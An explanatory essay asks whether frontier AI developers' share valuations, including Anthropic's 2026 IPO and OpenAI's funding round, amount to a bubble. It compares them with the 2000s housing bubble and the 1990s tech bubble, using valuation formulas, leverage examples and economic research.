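# Are the share valuations of frontier AI developers a bubble like housing in the 2000s or technology in the 1990s?

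## What a bubble is, and how AI developers are valued and funded

A bubble is a price well above what the asset is likely to pay its owner, held up by buyers who expect to sell to someone else for more. Investors and politicians are asking whether the shares of frontier AI developers, the companies that train the most capable AI models, are in a bubble. Three of these companies, Anthropic, OpenAI and SpaceX (which owns the developer xAI), are each valued above $1 trillion, and they have paid for their growth largely by selling shares. *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price* (Stan, 2026) reports that Senator Elizabeth Warren wrote to Anthropic's chief executive in October to warn that the company's stock-market listing could bring volatility and risk into the financial system.

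People who ask whether AI shares are a bubble usually compare them with two earlier bubbles. In the late 1990s investors bid up the shares of internet and telecommunications companies. The Nasdaq Composite, an index heavy with such companies, peaked in March 2000 and had lost more than three quarters of its value by October 2002. In the 2000s Americans bid up houses, and after prices turned down in 2006 the losses spread through mortgage lenders and banks and set off the financial crisis of 2008. The tech bubble is closer in subject, since its buyers were also guessing at the eventual profits of a new technology. The housing bubble is the standard example of how much harm a bubble can do, mostly because it was financed with borrowed money. Whether AI shares resemble either one depends on what "bubble" means and on who has funded the boom.

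### Fundamental value

An asset's fundamental value is what its future cash payments are worth today. A dollar next year is worth less than a dollar now, because the owner has to wait for it and may never get it. Investors therefore discount each payment by a yearly rate r that covers both time and risk. If C₁ is the payment one year from now, C₂ the payment in two years, and so on, the value V is:

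V = C₁/(1 + r) + C₂/(1 + r)² + C₃/(1 + r)³ + …

For a share, the payments are dividends and the money the company spends buying back its own shares. $100 due in ten years is worth about $39 today at a discount rate of 10%, or about $46 at 8%.

If the payments grow forever at a steady rate g that is lower than the discount rate r, the sum simplifies to V = C₁/(r − g). The value is very sensitive to both rates. A share that will pay $5 next year, discounted at 10%, is worth $100 if the payments grow by 5% a year and $167 if they grow by 7%. Nobody can tell 5% growth from 7% decades ahead, yet the difference raises the value by two thirds. The discount rate matters as much. Raising it from 10% to 11%, with growth still at 5%, lowers the share's value from $100 to $83.

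AI developers are an extreme case because nearly all of their value comes from profits expected in later years. Anthropic's revenue is growing several-fold a year, but the company still loses money. A valuation depends less on past earnings or losses than on the earnings investors expect, and a positive price on a loss-making company reflects confidence in later profits (Ro, *Some quick thoughts on Anthropic, mega IPOs, and 'existential risks to humanity'*, 2026). This dependence on later profits also means that a rise in interest rates hurts these shares more than most. Ten-year US government bonds yielded 5.02% on December 4 (Xinhua, *U.S. stocks sink as AI sell-off deepens on OpenAI revenue worries*, 2026), and investors who can earn that from the US Treasury will want a much higher return from a company whose profits are only forecast.

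### Three definitions and an objection

Under the simplest definition, a bubble is any price above fundamental value. This is hard to apply because nobody can observe fundamental value. Two careful analysts can estimate the growth rate, g, at 5% and 7% and disagree by two thirds about a fair price.

Another definition depends on why people buy. In its usual form, which the economist Joseph Stiglitz gave in 1990, a bubble exists when the price is high today only because investors believe it will be high tomorrow. Someone who plans to hold a share for a year expects a dividend, C₁, and a resale price, P₁, so she will offer P₀ = (C₁ + P₁)/(1 + r). If next year's buyer and all later buyers value the share by the payments still to come, today's price equals the present value of those payments. If each buyer instead trusts the next one to pay more, the price includes an extra amount that no future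 payments support. That amount has to grow at the rate r, or holders would do better elsewhere. At 10%, an unsupported $50 must become $55 next year and about $130 in ten years, so a bubble of this kind can't last long if the price stays flat.

Economic historians often prefer to define a bubble by its price movements, which anyone can check on a chart. Charles Kindleberger, who wrote the best-known history of financial manias, described a bubble as a long rise in price followed by a collapse. This definition can identify a bubble only after the price has collapsed. It also includes sound investments that had bad luck. If a rival released a far better model and a developer's shares fell by 80%, the chart would look like a bubble even if the old price had been reasonable given everything investors knew.

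Eugene Fama, a University of Chicago economist who shared the 2013 Nobel prize for work on asset prices, objects to how people use the word "bubble". In his Nobel lecture he defined a bubble as an irrational strong rise in prices that implies a predictable strong fall, and he argued that nobody had shown a reliable way to predict such falls. It is easy to find people who warned of a crash after it happens, but a fair test also has to count the warnings that were not followed by a crash. SpaceX is a small example. When it listed in June 2026, Ro recalls, commentators confidently declared the valuation ridiculous and the stock doomed, but in late October the shares traded about 10% above the offering price.

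Fama's condition helps guard against hindsight, but it is too strict as a definition. Olivier Blanchard and Mark Watson showed in 1982 that a price can be much too high even when betting against it earns nothing extra on average. Suppose the unsupported $50 has a one-in-five chance of vanishing each year. Investors who know this will keep the share only if the $50 grows by 37.5%, to $68.75, in a year when it survives. A four-in-five chance of $68.75 is worth $55 on average, which is the same 10% return as before. Someone who bets against the share loses in four years out of five and, over many tries, earns nothing extra, even though the price is $50 too high.

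The value and resale definitions work best together, giving the meaning stated at the top, a price well above fundamental value that is held up by buyers who expect to sell at a higher price. Testing for a bubble requires evidence about the profits needed to justify the price and about why people are buying. Evidence about motives is hard to get. On Anthropic's first day of trading, Google Finance's *Anthropic PBC (ANT) Stock Price & News* showed almost 312 million shares traded by 12:17 in New York, equal to nearly a third of the shares in the base offering. Some buyers clearly meant to resell within hours. But quick resale is common in popular listings, and trading volume counts a share each time it changes hands, so this is weak evidence about the people who still hold the stock.

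### Equity and debt

A company can raise money by selling equity or taking on debt. Equity means ownership shares. Shareholders are not promised repayment and absorb losses first, but they own whatever is left after everyone else has been paid. Debt is borrowed money that the borrower must repay on schedule, whatever happens to the price of the asset it was used to buy.

A fall in prices does more damage when investors have borrowed. An investor who buys $100 of shares with her own money and sees them drop by 30% has $70 left, and nobody can make her sell. If she had put in $20 and borrowed $80, the same drop would leave her with $70 of shares against an $80 debt. She would have lost all her own money, and the lender would stand to lose $10. If the shares had risen by 10% instead, she would have gained 50% on her $20. This magnifying effect is called leverage. Debt also limits how long she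 can hold the shares, because a borrower who can't pay has to sell, or the lender seizes the asset and sells it. Those sales push the price down for other borrowers.

A developer that sells shares has no date by which it must repay its shareholders. If the market halves its valuation, the shareholders take the loss and the company keeps the cash it has already raised. But if it later needs to sell more shares, it must issue twice as many to raise the same amount. That would matter a great deal to a company with large bills ahead. Deutscher (2026), in *OpenAI reportedly raises $11B in new funding at $1.25T valuation*, cites a July report in The Information that OpenAI has more than $665 billion of chip and data-center commitments. A compute commitment is a contract to pay for computing capacity in future years. It is not a loan, but like debt, it can come due even if the share price falls.

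### How a small sale prices a whole company

A valuation is the price of one share multiplied by the number of shares, even if few shares changed hands at that price. In a private funding round, a company and a group of investors agree on a price for some new shares, and the valuation applies that price to all the existing shares too. OpenAI plans to sell up to $20 billion of shares at a valuation of $1.25 trillion, so the sale of up to about 1.6% of the company sets the price for all of it. Deutscher reports that investors had wired $11 billion by November 6, which is less than 1% of the valuation. No one has offered $1.25 trillion for OpenAI, and the existing shareholders could not all sell at that price.

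Another reason prices in private rounds tend to be optimistic is that investors who think a private company is overpriced can't easily bet against it. They stay out, so the price reflects only the views of those who invest. Private investors also commonly get preferred shares, which pay them back first if the company later sells for a low price. These shares are worth more than employees' ordinary shares, but the headline valuation counts both at the same price. In a 2020 paper, Will Gornall and Ilya Strebulaev examined 135 American private companies with reported valuations above $1 billion and estimated that, after allowing for such terms, those valuations averaged 48% above fair value.

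Doubters do affect a valuation when too few investors are willing to buy. In September OpenAI sought $30 billion at a valuation of at least $1.4 trillion. It lowered both targets after investor interest fell short, and it moved its initial public offering (IPO, a company's first sale of shares on a stock exchange) from 2026 to the first half of 2027, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Delays IPO to First Half of 2027 as Fundraising Continues* (2026). As of December 1 it had not completed even the smaller round. Stan reports that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said in November that demand for AI shares far outstrips supply. The weak investor interest in OpenAI's own round suggests the opposite, at least at a valuation of $1.4 trillion. Demand was far larger in March, when OpenAI raised $122 billion, according to Deutscher.

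An IPO is a tougher test of a price because anyone can then buy or sell the shares on any trading day. SpaceX went public first, in June 2026, at $135 a share and a valuation of $1.77 trillion. It raised $75 billion, a record that Anthropic then broke (CBS News, *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO*, 2026). SpaceX also launches rockets and sells satellite internet, so its share price is a weaker guide to how investors value AI than Anthropic's.

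Anthropic priced its shares at $83 on November 18, above the planned range of $70 to $78. The base offering of 980 million shares raised $81.3 billion. The banks running the sale then used an option to sell 147 million more, which brought the IPO to $93.5 billion. Seven technology companies also bought $26.0 billion of shares privately at the same price, bringing the final total to $119.5 billion (Anthropic, 2026). Existing holders sold about 24 million of the IPO shares for roughly $2 billion, or about 2% of the IPO. Dina (2026), in *Anthropic shares fall over 10% as its total raise hits $119.5bn*, identifies these sellers as co-founders. Nearly all of the remaining IPO money went to the company.

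| Company | Latest large sale of shares | Money raised | Valuation at the sale | Portion of the company sold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SpaceX | IPO, June 2026 | $75 billion | $1.77 trillion | about 4% |
| Anthropic | IPO and private sale, November 2026 | $119.5 billion | about $1.5 trillion | about 8% |
| OpenAI | Private round, unfinished on December 1, 2026 | $11 billion of up to $20 billion | $1.25 trillion | 0.9% to 1.6% |

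Anthropic's share price has swung widely since then. The shares opened at $111.50 on November 19 and closed that day just above $97. On November 24 they touched $75.61 and closed at $81.91, below the offering price, according to Faridi's *Anthropic ($ANT) Share Price Falls Below $83 IPO Mark* (2026). By the morning of December 2 they were at $112.71, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic Surges 5.7% Intraday, Outpacing Its Own Supply Chain* (2026). On December 3 they reached a record $123.18 and traded at about $120, the latest price given in EconoTimes' *Anthropic Shares Hit Record Intraday High as Some Cybersecurity Stocks Rise* (2026). The record was 63% above the low of nine days earlier.

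A modest change in expected growth can move the present-value formula enough to produce such swings, so they don't prove that the price has nothing to do with value. They do suggest that investors are very unsure of their estimates. The longer record of IPOs is also a reason for caution. Ro cites data from Jay Ritter, a finance professor at the University of Florida, showing that the average IPO rises about 19% on its first day, and that someone who holds the average IPO for three years ends up about 21% behind the market.

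### Why the same company has two valuations

Anthropic was valued at about $1.5 trillion at its $83 offering price, according to Inquisitr's *Anthropic prices IPO at $83 a share, above planned range* (2026). The shares closed 17% higher a day later, yet Bhuiyan's *Anthropic closes first day of public trading at $1.3tn valuation* (2026) gave a lower figure because the two valuations count different shares. A basic count includes only existing shares. A fully diluted count adds shares the company has promised or may have to issue, such as those for employees' stock options and awards, and for notes that lenders can convert into shares.

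Dividing each valuation by its share price gives roughly 13 billion shares on the basic count and 18 billion fully diluted. At $120 a share, Anthropic is worth about $1.6 trillion on the basic count and $2.2 trillion fully diluted. The diluted count explains how Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic shares jump 34% at open in record Nasdaq debut*, could put the company above $2 trillion at the opening price.

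The diluted figure is better for judging a price against future profits, because each holder's portion of those profits shrinks as the promised shares are issued. It slightly overstates the valuation, since employees usually have to pay something to turn an option into a share. Private rounds normally use the diluted count too, so the fair comparison with Anthropic's $965 billion valuation in May is the $1.5 trillion at the IPO. For SpaceX, a rise from $135 to $148 a share would take the valuation from $1.77 trillion to about $1.94 trillion with the same share count. Ro puts it above $2 trillion at $148, so either the number of shares or the way of counting them must have changed.

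### Four layers of the "AI bubble"

Talk of an "AI bubble" usually treats four groups of companies as one, though they make money, and could lose it, in different ways. Developers such as Anthropic and OpenAI sell shares and subscriptions and spend most of the proceeds on computing. Much of that spending goes to the large cloud companies (Microsoft, Amazon, Google, Meta and Oracle), which build most AI data centers and mostly have large profits from older businesses to fall back on. Chip makers such as Nvidia, Advanced Micro Devices (AMD) and Broadcom supply the hardware. They already earn large profits, but those profits come from other companies' AI spending and would shrink with it. Specialist data-center owners such as CoreWeave, Nebius and IREN borrow heavily to buy chips and rent out the computing power. This group therefore includes their lenders, among them private credit funds, which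 lend investors' money outside the banks and the public bond market.

Share prices in these layers don't always move together. On November 23, *Anthropic Fizzles While the Market Sizzles* (Moadel, 2026) described AI infrastructure stocks surging on Jensen Huang's return to Nvidia while Anthropic slid. Two days later, *AI infrastructure stocks continue their slide, but Anthropic closes higher* (Deutscher, 2026) reported the reverse. The gap was wider over the whole autumn. Nvidia fell 47.5% between October 6 and November 20, according to figures in *Nvidia shares plunge as Anthropic can't stop the AI selloff* (Bomey, 2026), and another 7.8% on December 4, the day after Anthropic's record high. A claim that the bubble has burst may therefore be true of Nvidia but not of Anthropic.

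The layers still depend on one another. When the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI was falling behind its revenue targets, Oracle slid to its lowest price in more than three years, and CoreWeave, Nebius and IREN sank as well, according to The Straits Times' *Wall Street records sharp drop as Nvidia sparks fresh AI worries* (2026). OpenAI has no listed shares to sell, so investors sold its suppliers. (A report that Nvidia would file its quarterly accounts late hit the same shares that day, so OpenAI was not the only cause.)

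Some companies also operate in several layers at once. Google trains its own models, runs a cloud business and designs AI chips. It was one of the seven buyers in Anthropic's private share sale, along with Microsoft, Nvidia, AMD, Broadcom, the memory maker Micron and an arm of the chip manufacturer TSMC. All seven sell computing power or chips, or make parts for companies that do. When a supplier funds a customer that then spends the money on the supplier's products, the arrangement is called circular financing. If Anthropic ran into trouble, these companies could lose money on their Anthropic shares and lose orders at the same time.

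## How the housing bubble of the 2000s worked

After inflation, American house prices rose by nearly 80% between 1997 and 2006, then lost more than two thirds of that gain by 2012, according to *The 2000s Housing Cycle With 2020 Hindsight* (Chodorow-Reich, Guren and McQuade, 2022). Most Americans buy a home with a mortgage, so debt rose with prices. Household debt roughly doubled from 2000 to 2007, growing by $7 trillion, according to Mian and Sufi's *Household Debt and Defaults from 2000 to 2010*. Mian and Sufi attribute most of the increase to mortgage-related debt, which makes up 70% to 75% of what households owe.

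### The loop between lending and prices

Lending and house prices pushed each other up. When lenders accepted smaller down payments, weaker credit histories and less proof of income, people who previously couldn't get a mortgage could buy homes. The supply of houses grows slowly, so the added demand raised prices. A house is collateral for its mortgage, so the lender can seize and sell it if the borrower stops paying. Higher prices therefore made existing loans look safer, and lenders made more loans, which brought in more buyers.

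Rising prices also hid bad loans, because a borrower who fell behind could sell the house at a profit and repay the lender, or take out a new and larger mortgage. *Why Did So Many People Make So Many Ex Post Bad Decisions?* (Foote, Gerardi and Willen, 2012) examined borrowers with credit scores below 620, most of whom had a history of serious trouble with debt. Of those who took out loans from 2000 to 2005, more than 80% had either repaid or avoided serious delinquency two years later. A lender checking its own records would have concluded that most risky borrowers repaid their loans or kept up with them.

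People who already owned homes also borrowed against their gains. Mian and Sufi estimated that owners with credit scores below 700 borrowed about 25 cents for each extra dollar of home value, while owners with the highest scores borrowed almost nothing. This borrowing explains about half of the rise in homeowners' debt between 2002 and 2006, according to NBER's *Finance and Macroeconomics*.

### A house bought with 10% down

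Suppose a family buys a $300,000 house with $30,000 of its own money and a $270,000 mortgage. The table ignores interest, fees and repayments. Its last row uses the national fall in prices of almost 32% that Case, Shiller and Thompson (2012) give in *What Have They Been Thinking?*

| Change in price | Value of the house | Family's stake after the $270,000 debt | Return on the family's $30,000 | Return for an owner with no mortgage |
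|---|---|---|---|---|
| Up 10% | $330,000 | $60,000 | +100% | +10% |
| Down 10% | $270,000 | $0 | −100% | −10% |
| Down 32% | $204,000 | −$66,000 | everything lost, and $66,000 still owed | −32% |

A family that borrows against its gains builds up little equity to absorb a fall in price. After the 10% rise, a lender willing to finance 90% of the home's value will lend $297,000, so the family can take out $27,000 in cash and spend it. If the price then falls back to $300,000, the house is worth what the family paid for it, but the family owes $297,000 and has only $3,000 of equity left.

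Few owners were this exposed. The median homeowner, including those without a mortgage, owed about 35% of the home's value during the boom, and fewer than one in ten owed more than 90%, according to *The Housing Boom and Bust* (Kaplan, Mitman and Violante, 2019). But only about 5% of American homes change hands in a typical year, and those sales set the value of the rest, much as a small sale of shares sets the value of a private company. A minority of buyers with large mortgages could therefore have a big effect on prices.

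### What home buyers expected

Case and colleagues sent questionnaires to people who had just bought homes in Alameda and Orange counties in California, Middlesex County in Massachusetts, and Milwaukee County in Wisconsin. They ran the survey in 1988 and then every year from 2003, and had received 4,996 replies by 2012. Buyers reported how much they expected their home's value to change over the next 12 months and, in a separate question, the average yearly change they expected over the next ten years.

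Buyers' expectations for yearly price gains over the next ten years peaked in 2004 in three of the counties, at 17.4% in Orange County, 14.1% in Alameda and 10.6% in Middlesex. Milwaukee's peaked a year later at 11.9%. These figures are probably too high, because some people seem to have given the total rise over ten years instead of the yearly one. In a 2013 check, 22% of respondents gave the same number for the total and yearly rise. Shiller and Thompson (2022), in an update with the same title, cleaned the answers again and got 13.3% a year for Orange County in 2004 and 10.5% for all four counties together.

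Even 13.3% a year would multiply a home's price by about three and a half in a decade. Orange County prices rose by only about 11% in total between 2004 and 2014, or 1% a year, and they fell 41% between 2006 and 2009. Prices across ten large US cities had risen by a little over 10% a year from 1996 to 2006, so the average buyer expected similar growth for another decade. Expecting prices to keep rising because they have been rising is called extrapolation.

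Buyers were much more cautious about the coming year. In 2004, Orange County buyers expected a rise of about 12% over the next 12 months, and prices rose almost 19%. Their big mistake was about the long run, which matters more when deciding whether to buy. Case and colleagues found that the annual price growth buyers expected over ten years exceeded mortgage rates by about 6 percentage points in 2004. A buyer who believed that forecast and put 10% down could expect to earn roughly 60% a year on the down payment. With the re-cleaned survey answers, the gap is a little over 4 points, which still implies a return of more than 40%.

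The survey is limited because it covers four counties, most recipients didn't return the questionnaire, and recent buyers are likely to be more optimistic than everyone else. But their purchases set the price, so their optimism is relevant to a test for a bubble. Some of them stretched their finances to buy because they thought they could sell at a profit if they got into trouble (Brookings, *What have they been thinking?*, 2022), which is the resale motive in the definition of a bubble.

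Buyers' motives matter as well as prices in judging whether a housing boom is a bubble. National home prices rose 20% in the year to August 2021, faster than in any year of the 2000s boom. But buyers at the time expected gains of only about 4% a year over the following decade, and Shiller and Thompson declined to call the 2021 boom a bubble in the classic sense.

### The dispute over credit and beliefs

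Economists still disagree about what started the loop. Mian and Sufi stress the supply of credit to risky borrowers. Between 2002 and 2005, lending through private-label mortgage bonds, which carry no guarantee from a government-backed agency, grew from $200 billion to $800 billion a year, while the extra interest that risky borrowers paid fell. Higher demand for loans alone would have let lenders charge more, so the growth in lending at lower rates of extra interest suggests that lenders had become more willing to lend.

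Borrowers had not become richer either. The median real income of recent buyers with a mortgage fell between 2000 and 2005, the only such fall since 1980. Within cities, prices rose most in neighborhoods with low credit scores, although incomes there were falling behind. Mian and Sufi also looked at cities where builders could easily add houses. Prices there barely rose, and people had little reason to expect them to, yet mortgage lending still grew faster in neighborhoods with low credit scores. This is their best evidence that the growth in lending was not just a response to rising prices.

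Foote and colleagues, who worked at the Federal Reserve Banks of Boston and Atlanta, emphasize that borrowers, lenders and investors shared mistaken beliefs about house prices. They were arguing mainly against the popular story that mortgage insiders knowingly sold bad loans to ignorant outsiders. Their most striking evidence is a table published in August 2005 by analysts at the investment bank Lehman Brothers, who estimated losses on a pool of subprime mortgages (loans to borrowers with poor credit) under five paths for house prices. If prices fell by 5% a year, a case the analysts called "meltdown", the pool would lose 17.1%. It would lose 11.1% if prices stayed flat, and between 1% and 6% in the three cases where prices rose.

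These estimates were good. Prices fell further than in the meltdown case, and by 2012 forecasters put losses on similar loans at about 22%. But Lehman's analysts misjudged the odds. They gave the meltdown a 5% chance, flat prices 15%, and price growth of at least 8% a year 30%. With those odds, the expected loss was between 3% and 7%, which made the bonds look like a reasonable purchase.

Insiders also put their own money at risk. Six of the ten institutions with the largest subprime losses by June 2008, including Citigroup and Merrill Lynch, owned companies that made subprime loans. Executives at Bear Stearns, the investment bank most closely associated with the business, had invested in its failing mortgage funds. John Paulson, the hedge fund manager who profited most from the crash, had never traded mortgages before. Among borrowers who lost their homes from 2007 to 2010, 84% still had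 their original monthly payment when they first fell behind, so hidden jumps in payments did not cause most of the defaults.

This is strong evidence against the view that the bubble was simply the result of deceit, but it does not settle whether credit pushed prices up, because even sincere lenders can inflate a market. Mian and Sufi accept that over-optimistic lenders may have started the expansion of credit. They argue only that the extra lending then had an effect of its own.

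Later studies at first disagreed about whether beliefs or easier credit drove house prices. In Kaplan and colleagues' model of the US economy, beliefs drove prices, while easier credit affected home ownership, debt and foreclosures. They reasoned that a family that cannot get a mortgage usually rents a home of about the size it wants. If credit loosens and the family buys a similar home from a landlord, ownership rises but total demand for housing hardly changes. By contrast, *Drivers of the Great Housing Boom-Bust*, by Josue Cox and Sydney Ludvigson, found that credit conditions predicted later growth in house prices, while measures of beliefs did so only weakly.

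Guren and Greenwald (2025) explain much of this disagreement in *Do credit conditions move house prices?* The effect of credit on prices depends on how readily landlords sell. If they sell freely at a price based on rents, new buyers buy rental homes and prices don't change. If rental homes are hard to convert to owner-occupied ones, new buyers bid up the homes already for sale. Guren and Greenwald measured this using three separate changes in the supply of credit, including a 2004 decision that exempted national banks from state laws against predatory lending. The price-to-rent ratio responded at least 3.8 times as strongly as the home-ownership rate, so landlords were not meeting much of the demand by selling.

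Using that estimate in its model, AEA's *Market segmentation and housing prices* (2025) finds that looser credit standards explain 32% to 53% of the boom, and that looser standards and the fall in mortgage rates together explain 70%. If landlords sold freely, the two together would explain only 2%.

Credit and beliefs are also hard to separate because each affects the other. *Beliefs, Aggregate Risk, and the U.S. Housing Boom* (Jacobson, 2025) models buyers who become more optimistic about prices when credit loosens. Part of the optimism was justified. Chodorow-Reich and colleagues found that the places with the biggest booms also had the most price growth from 1997 to 2019, helped by rising incomes and a shortage of land. In their account, buyers noticed a real improvement but overestimated how far it would go. The most plausible reading of this research is that credit did a large part of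 the damage to prices, perhaps half or more, but could not have done so without lenders and buyers who expected prices to keep rising.

### How mortgage losses reached the banks

Lenders sold many of their mortgages to investment banks, which pooled them and sold bonds repaid from the borrowers' monthly payments, a process called securitization. The banks divided the bonds backed by each pool of about 2,000 subprime loans into layers. The bottom layer took the first losses, and the top layer, which credit-rating agencies graded AAA, lost money only after losses had wiped out the layers beneath it. The lower layers often made up more than 20% of the pool. If selling each foreclosed house recovered half of the loan, 40% of the borrowers could lose their homes before the top layer lost any money.

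This protection mostly held. Foote and colleagues show that fewer than 10% of the AAA private-label mortgage bonds issued in 2006 lost money. The worst losses came from a second round of pooling. Banks took 90 to 100 of the lower layers from different pools, combined them into a new security called a collateralized debt obligation (CDO), and divided that into layers too. About 90% of the AAA layers of the 2006 CDOs made from subprime bonds lost money.

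The CDOs failed because the layers they held failed together. Suppose a low layer covers losses between 5% and 10% of its pool. If the pool loses 22%, holders of that layer lose everything. A CDO made of a hundred such layers is safe only if most of the pools avoid losses of this size, and a nationwide fall in house prices hit nearly all of them. The banks were supposed to have sold the risk to investors, but they had kept large amounts of the AAA bonds and CDOs on their own books.

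Many of these banks had little money of their own to absorb losses and depended on loans that came due within days. At the end of 2007, Bear Stearns had $11.8 billion of equity and $383.6 billion of liabilities, and it borrowed as much as $70 billion overnight, according to the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission, the official US investigation. A 3% fall in the value of its assets would have wiped out its equity. The family that put 10% down was far less leveraged, and its mortgage lender could not demand full repayment the next day.

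Much of the overnight borrowing used bonds as collateral. Suppose a bank borrows $97 against $100 of mortgage bonds, which leaves the lender a $3 cushion, and renews the loan each day. If lenders grow nervous and will lend only $80 against the same bonds, the bank must find $17 at once or sell bonds into a falling market. Gary Gorton and Andrew Metrick found that, in this kind of lending between banks, the average cushion lenders demanded on a range of securitized bonds rose from nearly zero in early 2007 to almost half the bonds' value in late 2008. JPMorgan took over Bear Stearns with government help in March 2008, and Lehman Brothers went bankrupt that September.

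### Forced sales and lower spending

When house prices fall, a family that owes more than its home is worth can stay as long as it keeps up the payments. But if a parent loses a job and the family cannot pay, selling the home will not raise enough to clear the debt, and the lender forecloses, seizing the home and selling it. Each sale adds to the supply of homes and lowers prices nearby, which leaves more families owing more than their homes are worth. Chodorow-Reich and colleagues conclude that this spiral drove prices below their long-run level, which helps explain why prices recovered strongly after 2012.

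*Foreclosures, House Prices, and the Real Economy* (Mian, Sufi and Trebbi, 2011) found that foreclosures were a cause of falling house prices as well as a result, and that they also reduced home building and car sales. The paper compared states where lenders must go to court to foreclose with states where they need not, because court procedures slow foreclosures for reasons unrelated to the local economy.

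In 2007, borrowers in the bottom 40% by credit score accounted for 73% of delinquent debt (Mian and Sufi 2015). By 2009, more than 10% of household debt was delinquent. Economists at the Federal Reserve Bank of Chicago estimated that there were about 3.8 million foreclosures from 2007 to 2010.

The fall in prices erased nearly $7 trillion of homeowners' equity, and families cut their spending. Kaplan and colleagues estimate that the loss of housing wealth directly lowered household spending by about 4%, around half of the actual drop. They think people spent less mainly because they were poorer. Mian and Sufi put more weight on debt, and point out that the counties where it had grown fastest before 2006 later had the worst recessions. Comparisons between countries show the same pattern. Housing starts also fell 79% in two years, from an annual rate of 2.27 million to under 500,000. The recession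 lasted from December 2007 to June 2009, the economy shrank by about 4%, and unemployment reached 10% in October 2009.

### What to look for in AI

Four features of the housing bubble are needed for a comparison with AI developers:

- **Leveraged buyers.** They hold the asset with so little of their own money that a modest fall in price can force them to sell.
- **Lenders who rely on rising collateral.** Their borrowers can repay only by selling or refinancing at a higher price.
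- **Expectations of endless rises.** Buyers project recent price growth many years ahead and pay accordingly.
- **Losses inside the banking system.** Banks, or other firms that must renew their borrowing every few days, own the asset or have lent against it.

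## How the tech bubble of the 1990s worked

The technology bubble of the late 1990s consisted of two linked booms. Investors bid up the shares of internet companies, which raised most of their money by selling equity. Meanwhile, telecom companies borrowed heavily to build networks for the internet traffic they expected. Internet companies spent much of what they raised on equipment and network capacity, and telecom companies used the internet's growth to justify larger loans. The tech bubble is often said to differ from the housing bubble because it was funded by equity, which is mostly true of internet companies but not of telecoms.

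### The rush to sell shares

From 1990 to 1998, about 400 American companies went public each year, and their shares rose about 15% on the first day. In 1999 the average first-day gain was 71%. The figures come from Ritter (2026), in *Initial Public Offerings*, and leave out very small offerings and some special types, such as those of banks and investment funds.

| Period | IPOs per year | Average first-day gain | Money raised per year | Companies with losses |
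|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1980–1989 | 205 | 7% | $5 billion | 19% |
| 1990–1998 | 402 | 15% | $25 billion | 32% |
| 1999 | 476 | 71% | $65 billion | 76% |
| 2000 | 380 | 56% | $65 billion | 81% |
| 2001–2025 | 113 | 19% | $32 billion | 61% |

In 1999 and 2000, the shares of 193 companies doubled on their first day of trading, compared with 14 in the previous two years. Companies that went public in 1999 and 2000 raised $129 billion, and investors who bought at the offering price gained $67 billion on paper by the end of the first day. Losses among newly public companies are a weaker sign of a bubble now than they were then. Most companies that have gone public since 2001 were losing money, partly because so many were young drug developers with no sales.

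Established companies were also adding shares. Lamont's *Bubble Watch, Part 3* reports that four of the five most valuable Nasdaq companies of March 2000 (Microsoft, Cisco, Intel and Sun Microsystems) had issued more shares than they bought back. Oracle, the fifth, had bought back more than it issued. WorldCom's share count more than doubled between 1997 and 2000, mostly because it paid for its 1998 merger with the phone company MCI in shares. Lamont, a former finance professor who now manages money at Acadian Asset Management, treats heavy issuance as a sign that managers think their shares are expensive. Share count is an imperfect measure of this because it also rises when employees exercise stock options.

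Prices were very high compared with profits. In March 2000 the S&P 500, an index of large American companies, stood at nearly 30 times the past year's earnings, about twice its long-run average. That month Jeremy Siegel, a finance professor at the University of Pennsylvania, warned in the Wall Street Journal that several of the largest technology companies traded at more than 100 times earnings, with Cisco at almost 150. Under the steady-growth formula, with a 10% discount rate, a price of 150 times next year's payment is justified only if payments grow by 9.3% a year forever. No company can keep that up, because it would eventually outgrow the whole economy. A price like Cisco's therefore required payments to grow much faster than that for many years before slowing. Cisco later earned large profits, but its shares did not close above their March 2000 peak until December 2025.

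Most internet companies had no earnings to compare with their prices. Ofek and Richardson (2003), in *DotCom Mania*, mention an earlier calculation of theirs that gave internet companies the profits they would have had at ordinary profit margins. To justify the share prices, even those imaginary profits had to grow several times as fast as the profits of the fastest-growing 2% of companies over the previous 40 years. (Some economists still defend Nasdaq prices of the time as a reasonable bet on very uncertain growth.)

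### Why optimists set the price

An investor who thinks a share is overpriced can sell it short. She borrows the share from an owner, sells it, and hopes to buy it back more cheaply before she has to return it. If she can't borrow it, she can only decline to buy it, and the price then depends on the investors who value the share most highly. Suppose three investors think a share is worth $50, $80 and $120, and the most optimistic one has enough money to buy all the shares on sale. The price will be near $120, although the average estimate is about $83.

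The price can even go above what the most optimistic investor thinks the share is worth. *Speculative Investor Behavior in a Stock Market with Heterogeneous Expectations* (Harrison and Kreps, 1978) shows this with a share that pays either $1 or nothing each year. Investors value a dollar due next year at 75 cents today, and nobody can sell short. After a year with no dividend, one group of investors, A, puts the chance of a dividend next year at one in two, while another group, B, puts it at one in three. After a year with a dividend, A puts the chance at one in three and B at three in four.

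Group B always puts the higher value on holding the share forever, so it might seem that B would own all the shares and set the price. But after a year with no dividend, A thinks one is likely soon, and knows that B will then pay $1.91. The chance to resell makes the share worth $1.75 to A, when B would pay only $1.45 to hold it forever. B can now expect to sell the share back to A for at least $1.75 after a bad year, so B will pay more than $1.91 after a good one, which raises A's offer again. The process settles when each price equals the highest bid for one more year of ownership. If p₀ is the price after a year with no dividend and p₁ the price after a year with one:

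p₀ = 0.75 × [½ × p₀ + ½ × (1 + p₁)]

p₁ = 0.75 × [¼ × p₀ + ¾ × (1 + p₁)]

| Last year's dividend | Worth to A if held forever | Worth to B if held forever | Market price |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $1.33 | $1.45 | $1.85 |
| $1 | $1.22 | $1.91 | $2.08 |

After a bad year, the price is 27% above the highest value any investor puts on the dividends. This is a bubble in the full sense, even though every investor is behaving sensibly given her beliefs.

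*Overconfidence and Speculative Bubbles* (Scheinkman and Xiong, 2002) adds a reason for the disagreement. In its model, two groups of investors see the same news, but each trusts a different source too much, so they take turns being the more optimistic group. Owning a share therefore includes the option to sell it to the other group when that group becomes more optimistic. The bubble is larger when investors are more overconfident and when the business is harder to predict, and it comes with frantic trading. Slowing the trading does little to shrink the bubble. In one calculation, a tax of more than 1% on each trade reduced it by only about a tenth. This may help explain why bubbles also occur in housing, where buying and selling are expensive.

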